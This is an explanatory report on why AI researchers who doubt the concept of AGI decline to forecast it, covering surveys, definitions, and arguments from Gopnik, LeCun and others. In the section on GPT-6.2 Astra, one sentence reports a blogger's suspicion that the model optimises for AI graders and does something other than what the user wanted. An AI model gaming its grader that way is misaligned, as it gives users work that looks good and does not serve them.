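# Why AI researchers who doubt the concept of AGI decline to forecast it

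## What AGI means and how its arrival is forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though people who use the term disagree over almost every word of that definition. Researchers have been asking for decades when it will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the fall of 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047.

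Some experts reply that the question has no answer. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part in its 2012–2013 expert poll and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". If Gopnik is right, the researchers who produced the 2047 estimate may have been trying to date an event that has no clear definition. But if the forecasters are right, refusals like Dreyfus's leave gaps in the survey data. The two camps may also mean different things by AGI, as often happens in this subject.

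*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that 2047 was still the latest figure from a large expert survey in early 2026, but that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had by then moved to the 2030s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a newer survey in which half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the term many surveys use in place of AGI, by 2030. Epoch AI likens these respondents to junior AI professionals with views common among AI safety researchers, so they do not represent the field as a whole. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or might be about to, with its model Astra, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

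### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. According to an overview by METR, which evaluates AI systems, he defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

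The phrase was coined again, independently, around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls not loving the term. He writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problems better than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside some very abstract mathematics. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, thus conceded much of what its critics now say, but he kept it because some systems are more general than others.

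Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells Scientific American that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played, and who wanted to return to its original goal. Early tests of general intelligence included physical chores, such as walking into a stranger's house and making coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says people then dropped the physical requirement. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

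### Four definitions

Four definitions often come up in arguments about timelines. A timeline is a date, or a probability by a date, for the arrival of AGI or some substitute for it.

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Müller and Bostrom left the term out of their poll to avoid its associations, and asked instead about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

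More demanding definitions require a system to do every task, or nearly every one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this wording in order to attack it. Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition that is not limited to cognitive tasks. Their high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

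The most recent of the four definitions comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. A machine counts as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues divide this into separate abilities, using a theory psychologists derived from a century of test results, and then give the machine the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

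| Definition | How much the machine must do | How well | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | Most of it, with high autonomy | Better than humans | Whether "most" is a share of wages, of hours or of kinds of work |
| Human professions | Most of them | At least as well as a typical human | Whether "most professions" means most job titles or the jobs that most people hold |
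| Every task | All, except where being human is the advantage | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether respondents picture physical work when they read "task" |
| Educated adult | The whole range of tested cognitive abilities | As well as a well-educated adult, or better | Whether it counts if a person must prompt the machine |

A machine could do every kind of desk work better than people do, yet cost more than the staff it could replace and be unable to fold a shirt. It would probably be AGI by the educated-adult definition, since the tests are cognitive. It would not be AGI by the every-task definition, because it can't fold a shirt and costs more than human workers. Whether it would meet OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy is desk work and on who measures it.

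Real systems raise the same difficulty because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged". They beat experts at some things and fail at others that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, reports that systems tested in 2024 and 2025 did very well in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, especially in long-term memory. Such a system could do a good deal of paid work and still fall short of the educated-adult standard, which requires matching an educated adult in every area.

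Some people think AGI has already arrived. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, so he dates AGI to those models. Someone who holds this view and someone who uses the every-task definition can agree about everything today's machines do and still disagree by decades about when AGI arrives.

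### How a survey produces a year

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on how many years remained until computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". Modern surveys also collect probabilities. Müller and Bostrom had their respondents assume that science would continue without major disruption, then name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

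A respondent who answers 2030, 2045 and 2090 thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The further apart the years are, the less certain the respondent is. Pollsters then put everyone's 50% years in order and take the middle one, the median. If five people give 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2076. If the last person had answered 3000 instead, the median would still be 2045, but the mean would be 2236. Pollsters prefer the median because some people guess very late dates, which pull the mean later, and nobody can guess a date much earlier than now to balance them.

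A "median of 2045 for a 50% chance" means that each respondent gave the year by which they personally thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and that 2045 was the middle answer.

Grace and colleagues combined their answers differently. Half of their respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied years, as above. The other half got fixed dates (for HLMI: 10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and supplied probabilities. Either way each person provided three points, and through these the researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that person *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*. (They used the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times.) They then averaged the curves,

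$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t),$$

and read off the year in which the average reaches one half. That year is 2047.

The year 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, which may differ from the middle person's answer. If three people give HLMI a 90%, a 45% and a 15% chance of arriving by some year, the average is 50%, so the researchers would report that year, although two of the three think HLMI will more likely than not take longer. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. When the same survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the year was 2116.

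Both methods use only numerical forecasts, so they exclude anyone who doesn't give one. Readers can't tell from the published arrival year whether anyone was excluded.

### Five ways to decline

In this report, declining to forecast AGI means giving no date when asked for one. Researchers do this in several ways, some of which reveal more than others.

Researchers who decline to forecast AGI most often do so by ignoring the survey. They may reject the concept of AGI, dislike the pollsters, or be busy. Dreyfus was unusual in writing back, and complained both of bias in the questionnaire and of "the failure of all work in AI". The second complaint is about the field's progress, and a person could make it while finding the idea of AGI clear.

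Other researchers take the survey but skip the question. Grace and colleagues let respondents skip every question but one. A skip reveals slightly more than not responding at all, because it shows that the person read the question and moved on, but it doesn't show why they did.

A respondent can also mark the question as ill-posed, if the form has a box for it. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) included one in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers who work on language technology. Their instructions reserved it for people who reject the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who think the statement does not admit "any coherent interpretation". There were separate boxes for people who knew too little to answer and people who preferred not to say. Of the five options, only the ill-posed box records an objection to the question itself. However, the survey did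 not ask for dates. It asked whether AGI should be a priority and whether recent work was a step toward it, and deliberately left the term undefined so that respondents could answer using the definition they thought the field should use. Müller and Bostrom did ask for dates, and their form had a list of years, a box marked "never" and a space for comments.

A survey respondent who answers that AGI will "never" arrive usually accepts the concept and is making a very pessimistic forecast rather than refusing to make one. Similarly, someone who says that people will never travel faster than light knows what such travel would be. But "never" is also a true answer about logically impossible things, such as a staircase that only goes up and ends where it began, so a respondent who considers AGI nonsense may choose it because no other option fits better. Pollsters also treat the answer inconsistently.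 Müller and Bostrom left it out of their averages, while Grace and colleagues entered it as 100 million years.

Finally, an expert can answer a different question. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, grants in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that newer models are useful in many ways, but adds, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent." Sarma and colleagues also change the question for policymakers, from "when will AGI arrive?" to how to prepare for a range of possible futures. But they review the forecasts at length first and use a working definition of AGI, so changing the question is weak evidence that someone thinks the original one is meaningless.

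### Incoherent, vague or contested

People who call AGI "ill-defined" may be making any of three complaints, and the complaints have different consequences for forecasting.

A concept is incoherent if it describes no possible state of affairs, or no single one. For example, a vehicle that is best at everything would have to carry more than a truck and park in less space than a bicycle. A dealer could not say when it will be in stock, and more engineering would not help, because the requirements conflict. Gopnik's objection to general intelligence is similar. Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with others. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but the same rapidly changing minds make them bad long-term planners. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes a related objection to definitions that use humans as the standard.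 It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general.

A concept is vague if it has clear cases on both sides and an unclear border between them. No one can name the minute when day becomes night, for example, but everyone can predict that it will be dark by midnight. OpenAI's Sam Altman treats AGI as vague in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, saying that two people will probably not agree on the month or even the year in which it arrived. This vagueness is only a minor problem for forecasters. If the unclear period lasts a few years, the arrival date is imprecise by that much, and a forecast of "some time in the 2030s" is still possible.

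A concept is contested if its users disagree about what it should mean because they have different values or goals. Two parents can know every fact about a school and still dispute whether it is good, because one cares about exam results and the other about whether the children are happy. AGI was contested to some degree from the start. Mitchell describes it as a return to the field's original goal, but Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, calls the term "a pejorative". In Bryson's view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those wasting their time on narrow problems. That dispute is about which research deserves respect, so more careful wording would not settle it. Each side could still forecast AGI by its own standard, but without a shared standard they have no reason to pool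 their forecasts.

A researcher can hold all three complaints at once, and none of them determines how a researcher will decline to forecast. Someone who finds AGI incoherent might ignore the survey invitation, answer "never", or discuss usefulness instead. Someone who finds it merely vague and is short of time might do the same.

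## The view that there is no general intelligence to reach

Incoherence is the most damaging of the three complaints for a forecaster, because an incoherent event cannot have even a rough date. The best-known researchers to make this complaint are Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Both have said, in almost the same words, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but their reasons differ, and LeCun objects to much less than his words suggest.

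### Gopnik on trade-offs

Gopnik told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, that there are only different kinds of intelligence, which trade off against each other, and no "one magic thing". People often picture intelligence instead as one quantity that builds up until about age 35 and then declines.

Gopnik's main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, which she takes from computer science. Someone looking for the best of an enormous number of possible solutions can start from one they already have and make small changes, keeping the ones that help. This is efficient, but it will never reach a much better solution that lies far away. They can instead jump around at random, which wastes most of the effort but occasionally lands somewhere new. Gopnik says nobody can do both at the same time. The best strategy is to begin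 with big random jumps and gradually settle down to small changes, a method computer scientists call simulated annealing, and she thinks childhood is evolution's version of it. In her group's experiments, adults did better than children when the obvious hypothesis was correct, but four-year-olds did better than college undergraduates when an unlikely hypothesis was correct.

Gopnik thinks the same holds for AI. According to the Santa Fe Institute (2025), which hosted one of her lectures, she argues that different types of AI suit different capacities. Systems that learn by trial and error, driven by something like curiosity, can help with exploration, while large language models pass on culture.

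This is decent evidence that "more intelligent" has no single meaning, even among people. It is weaker evidence about the limits of machines, because a trade-off only limits what can be done with fixed resources. A student with one evening to revise must choose between history and chemistry, but with a month could do better at both. A machine with enough memory and speed might explore better than a four-year-old and plan better than an adult, even if giving up one ability would make it better still at the other.

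Gopnik has also said what would change her view of current systems. At an event supported by the John Templeton Foundation, she described a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. She compared this to the intelligence of a two-year-old. People could observe such a system, so they could forecast its arrival whether or not they accept the idea of general intelligence.

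### LeCun on specialized humans

LeCun objects that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, when human intelligence isn't general. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast in December 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His favorite example is chess, where people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, says that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess compared with other humans, but that it isn't particularly hard to write a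 program that beats him.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain and today's large AI models come close to this because both are approximately Turing machines (the idealized computers of mathematical theory). He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

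LeCun and his co-authors answer that even if human brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

LeCun seems right about Turing machines. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, including one that learns, and nobody thought those computers were generally intelligent. But Hassabis seems right about the word "general". People who call human intelligence general usually mean that the same brain can learn chess, tax law and how to fly a plane, none of which it evolved to do, rather than that it can solve every possible problem. This kind of generality comes in degrees, and the $30 chess gadget has almost none.

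The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). They also agree that machines will reach that level somehow. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but adds, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with."

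So LeCun has a definite future event in mind, and his argument gives him no reason to refuse to date it. He has partly done so already by calling people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis said at Google's 2026 developer conference that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder. LeCun has a financial interest in the dispute, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). He is betting on "world models", which predict the results of actions, instead of language models. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI.

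LeCun and his co-authors want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They reject AGI definitions that are infeasible, impossible to assess or inconsistent. Most often they call a definition inconsistent, because one that refers to humans or to paid work isn't truly general. This is an objection to the label, since if Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "educated-adult AI", the inconsistency would be gone and every test would be the same. LeCun and his co-authors expect this reply, and answer that the name of a field's final goal affects what people try to build. That may be a good reason to rename the goal, but it isn't a reason to refuse a forecast. SAI is also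 stricter than most definitions of AGI, and a pollster could ask when it will arrive.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument, telling Manyika that a completely general intelligence can never exist because of the same reasoning that underlies the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these in 1997. Theirs is about methods that search for the best solution to a problem, but a related theorem about prediction is easier to picture.

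Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones, and must guess the fourth. The first three are 1, 1, 1. One learner guesses that the pattern will continue, and another guesses that it will break. Only two strings start this way, 1111 and 1110, so if all strings are equally likely, each learner has a 50% chance of being right. The same goes for every other opening. Over all 16 strings the two learners tie with each other, and with a coin toss. More generally, for any two learning methods *a* and *b*,

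$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}E(a,f)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}E(b,f),$$

where *F* is the set of all possible problems of a given size and *E(a, f)* is the error that method *a* makes on the cases of problem *f* that it hasn't seen. If a method does better than a coin toss on some problems, it must do worse on others.

The no free lunch theorem rules out a system that does well at every logically possible problem. LeCun and his co-authors use it against Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", counting every computable environment. But the theorem doesn't quite apply even to this definition, because it assumes equal weights and Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

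The no free lunch theorem shows very little about AGI as most people use the term. It averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of these have no pattern to find, like a string of random digits. The real world is full of patterns, and a learner that expects them to hold does far better than one that expects them to fail. The theorem doesn't limit how many of the problems people care about could be solved by a single system. It also can't distinguish a broad system from a narrow one, since Carlsen, a chess program and a coin toss perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Hassabis could therefore accept the theorem without giving up his position.

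*AI Must Embrace Specialization* also argues that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one. But this assumes the tasks have little in common, and they often overlap. Someone who learns algebra, for example, has also learned part of physics. The paper grants that training a system on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share a structure, and can harm it when they compete. It concludes that the same system should not fold both proteins and laundry. This is plausible advice for anyone who wants the best possible protein folder, but AGI only has to match people, and a general system may outperform every human at a task even if the best specialized system is better still.

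### Why "human level" may not be a point on a scale

The observations about trade-offs and specialization also support a more serious argument, which doesn't depend on what "general" means:

1. There are many cognitive abilities.
2. In machines, they do not rise together.
3. No neutral rule combines them into one total.
4. So "human level" does not name a point on a scale.

Brain injuries are good evidence for the first step. As Musser notes, people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can sometimes still do math, play chess and compose music.

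To illustrate the third step, suppose there are only three abilities and a typical human scores 60 on each. System A scores far above the human on two of them and far below on the third. System B scores slightly above the human on two and slightly below on the third.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, ability 3 counted double | At least 60 on every ability? |
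|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 56.3 | No |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 55 | 63.3 | 61.3 | No |

With equal weights, both systems score above human level, and A scores higher. If the third ability counts double, A falls below human level and B stays above it. If a system must score at least 60 on every ability, neither passes.

Let *w* be the third ability's share of the total weight, with the rest split equally between the other two. A's average is then 92.5 − 72.5*w*, and B's is 67.5 − 12.5*w*. A scores higher than B when *w* is below about 0.42. A falls below the human when *w* exceeds about 0.45, and B does when *w* exceeds 0.6. Someone could therefore make either system count as human-level, or not, by choosing the weight.

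Measuring A or B can't show which weight is correct. If the third ability is long-term memory, it matters little to a person who wants quick answers to unrelated questions but a lot to a company that wants a colleague for the next five years. Equal weights aren't neutral either. If a tester splits the first ability into two tests, and A scores 95 on both, A's average rises from 68.3 to 75 although A hasn't changed.

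The commentator Mike Brock makes a similar complaint in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). He writes that the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities "has never been earned", and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". But psychologists do have some evidence that intelligence is a single quantity, at least in people.

### The general factor

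People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles with shapes, although the two tasks look unrelated. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, or *g*. In the simplest version, person *i*'s score on test *j* is

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the person's general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as specific skills and luck. If scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the "everything else" terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Tests with λs of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56.

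If *g* applied to machines, it would answer the third step of the argument, because the λs would provide weights that nobody had chosen to suit themselves. But psychologists calculate *g* from differences among people's scores, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it, however important that ability is. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no *g* to find, no matter how intelligent people were. A person's *g* shows where they stand among other people, so it can't be used to measure how far people as a whole are from a machine.

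Some researchers doubt that *g*, or general intelligence, exists even in people. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan tells Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect a culture's values and conditions at a particular time. High schoolers now pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan attributes this to more inherited knowledge and different priorities rather than greater intelligence.

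Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that ability in one skill often predicts ability in similar skills in humans, but not in AI. Exam designers rely on this link in humans. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also read a client's letter and notice what is missing, so examiners don't need to test that separately. They also assume that candidates haven't memorized large amounts of text from the internet. Neither assumption is safe when a language model passes the same exam.

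Machines could still have a general factor of their own. Agüera y Arcas suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, and he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in these models. Epoch AI also ranks models on a single scale, its Capabilities Index. If better models tend to be better at most things, the second step of the argument is too strong and should be weakened to the claim that abilities rise at very different rates. But a general factor among models wouldn't be enough to give "human level" a clear meaning. It would rank models against each other, and putting a human on the same scale only makes sense if the human has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a model with the same total.

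### How uneven the models of late 2026 are

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the clearest recent example of uneven abilities. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills. It needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, with its cyber safeguards switched off, the model solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated company network built without a deliberate way in.

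Early users were less impressed. 凤凰网 reports that Theo Browne, who tested the model before its release, praised its reviews of other models' work and called it world-class at 3D and games, but also called it OpenAI's worst model release ever. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models, including Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its Capabilities Index.

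The evidence for Astra's weaknesses is less solid than the evidence for its strengths. Browne and Mowshowitz report impressions, and Hong's standard is that of one small research organization. It's also unclear whether Astra lacks an ability. Mowshowitz suspects that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, so it may be able to tell what the user wants and do something else. An employer would count that as a failure either way, but a psychologist measuring capacity might not. Anyone adding up a total would also have to choose between these standards first.

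Still, the gap is hard to explain away, and it is also a difficulty for LeCun's proposal. He and his co-authors want to measure intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that. Astra beats people on this test but still isn't a satisfactory colleague. Learning speed seems to be another ability that can be more advanced than a system's other abilities, at least when the system is learning games.

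### Which definitions the argument refutes

The argument from scales counts against any definition that needs a single scale but doesn't provide one. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed levels of AGI from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" to "superhuman". As Scientific American points out, they didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must master to count as general. Until someone does, Astra could be at several levels at once. Casual claims that a model is "80% of the way to human level" have the same defect.

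Definitions based on paid work, such as OpenAI's and the similar one that Sarma and colleagues use, are easier to defend. They also need weights, but these can come from economic data, such as each kind of work's share of total wages. Wages aren't a neutral measure of intelligence. They leave out unpaid care, and they shift as machines take over tasks, so anyone who uses them has to choose a year. But a definition that depends on such a choice can still be coherent, as long as someone states the choice. LeCun and his co-authors call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. If they are right, AGI could still arrive, though people might not notice when it did.

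The every-task definition that Grace and colleagues use needs no weights, so some forecasters reply that it still works when a system's abilities are uneven. A system that scores 65, 62 and 61 on the three abilities beats a human who scores 60 on each, under any weighting. The definition still requires choosing which humans to compare the system with, and Goertzel tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". But an arbitrary threshold can still have a date that is known in advance, as a person's eighteenth birthday does.

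Suppose system A's weak ability improves by 10 points a year while the other two stay the same. With equal weights, A is above human level today. If the weak ability counts double, A reaches human level in nine months, when its score on that ability reaches 27.5. If A must score at least 60 on every ability, it reaches human level in four years.

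## The view that AGI is too contested to be a scientific target

Some critics object to AGI mainly because someone has to choose a rule for adding up a machine's abilities, and people who want different things from AI will choose different rules. These critics can accept that general intelligence is possible. They think AGI is a bad goal for a science or a bad thing to put a date on, and someone can hold either view without the other.

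MIRI (2013), a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, already listed "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it" among the objections it heard most often. More recent critics try to explain why people still dispute the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who thought that people never stop disputing words such as "art" because they use these words both to describe a thing and to praise it. "Intelligence" is similar. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4, and critics objected. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, so more tests of GPT-4 would not have ended the argument.

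### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against AGI as a goal. Its 16 authors come from universities, companies and nonprofits. They describe six "traps" that AI researchers already face and that they think talk of AGI makes worse, but they don't define AGI.

They call the first trap the illusion of consensus: because everyone uses the same word, people assume that everyone wants the same thing. Three of them had already disputed this. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorted existing definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values. The 2025 paper doesn't treat disagreement as a defect in itself. It notes that researchers also disagree about privacy and fairness, and cites work arguing that disputes about privacy are useful because they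 let the idea adapt to new technology. But it argues that people mostly fail to notice the dispute over AGI.

The second trap is bad science. If researchers don't say exactly what they are looking for, nobody can show that they haven't found it. For example, one group described a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" without checking whether it resembles human imagination. Other researchers show that a tool scores well but never say what result would have counted as failure, or present an accidental finding as if they had set out to test it.

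Two more traps concern how people choose goals. One is to present a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence as an example, because any account of intelligence favors some abilities over others, much as any account of health favors some states of the body. The other trap, the "goal lottery", is to adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. The paper argues that this explains why researchers chase top benchmark scores, and it criticizes OpenAI's definition, which measures AI by economic value, on the same grounds.

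Developers who say that a system will be general can put off deciding what it is for. The paper calls this "generality debt", after technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers take now and have to fix later. It lists eight things that "generality" can mean, including the variety of tasks a system performs, success on tasks it didn't see in training, and performance that surprises people. The last trap is exclusion. Developers say that AGI will serve everyone and replace experts in many fields, but few of the people affected have any say in the goals. Even top universities can afford only a fraction of the computing power that large companies have.

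Most of these objections give no reason to decline a forecast. Someone can think that AGI is a bad goal, chosen for bad reasons by too few people, and still expect companies to reach it in ten years. Similarly, a resident might object that a planned stadium is a waste of money and that the mayor chose the site as a favor to a friend, without asking the neighbors. The resident could be right about all of this and still predict that the stadium will open in 2031. The illusion of consensus, bad science and generality debt matter more to forecasters because they concern what "AGI" means. A pollster who wrongly assumes that respondents share a definition will combine answers to different questions.

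### The proposed alternative

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose those goals. This might mean dividing computing power more evenly among projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, but don't think AI research should start by assuming it needs one.

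Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. Their main example is the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, because it separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but give three reasons for keeping their own position. People often want AGI because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The word also has such strong cultural associations that people will project utopias and dystopias onto it however carefully researchers define it. Finally, they argue that if the field does want one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

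The first reason is fair, although it will only persuade people who already prefer many goals to one. The second is plausible but would need evidence about how readers react to careful definitions. The third is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because people disagree about what benefits humans at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The authors would reply that democratic debate can make that disagreement explicit, but people could debate the meaning of AGI in the same way.

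A forecaster can side with the opposing view without settling any of this. A definition used in a forecast has to be clear, but it doesn't have to be good for the field. The paper doesn't argue against forecasting dates, and its first recommendation would help forecasters because a specific goal is much easier to turn into a question with a definite answer.

### Forecasting poverty

People also measure and forecast things whose definitions they dispute, such as poverty. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than about $3 a day, while many European statisticians set the line at 60% of median income. The choice depends partly on values, such as whether one thinks poverty means going hungry or being unable to live as one's neighbors do.

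A household that earns $9,000 a year in a country where the median is $20,000 is poor by a fixed line of $10,000 and by a relative line of 60% of the median, or $12,000. If every income rises by half, the household earns $13,500 and the relative line rises to $18,000, so the household is still poor by the relative line but no longer by the fixed one. An economist who expects such growth can forecast that fixed-line poverty will fall and relative poverty will not. These forecasts are compatible, and the economist can make both without deciding what poverty really is.

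A contested concept can still be forecast, as long as the forecaster says which definition they mean. But an economist wouldn't average forecasts based on two definitions of poverty and publish the result as "the" outlook for poverty. The median answer to a question about AGI has the same problem if some respondents use OpenAI's definition and others have in mind a system that matches an educated adult. Definitions aside, poverty is easier to forecast because statisticians have decades of income data, while there are no earlier AGIs to study.

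The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares the term "AGI" to "word processor". That term wasn't based on a science of secretarial ability, and word processors never did everything a 1960s secretary did, but they did enough to change the job completely. The post suggests that AGI could likewise mean a machine that does a set of tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone. If this is right, an employer or a labor economist might want to forecast AGI even if the concept is useless to science.

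### Who benefits from the definitions

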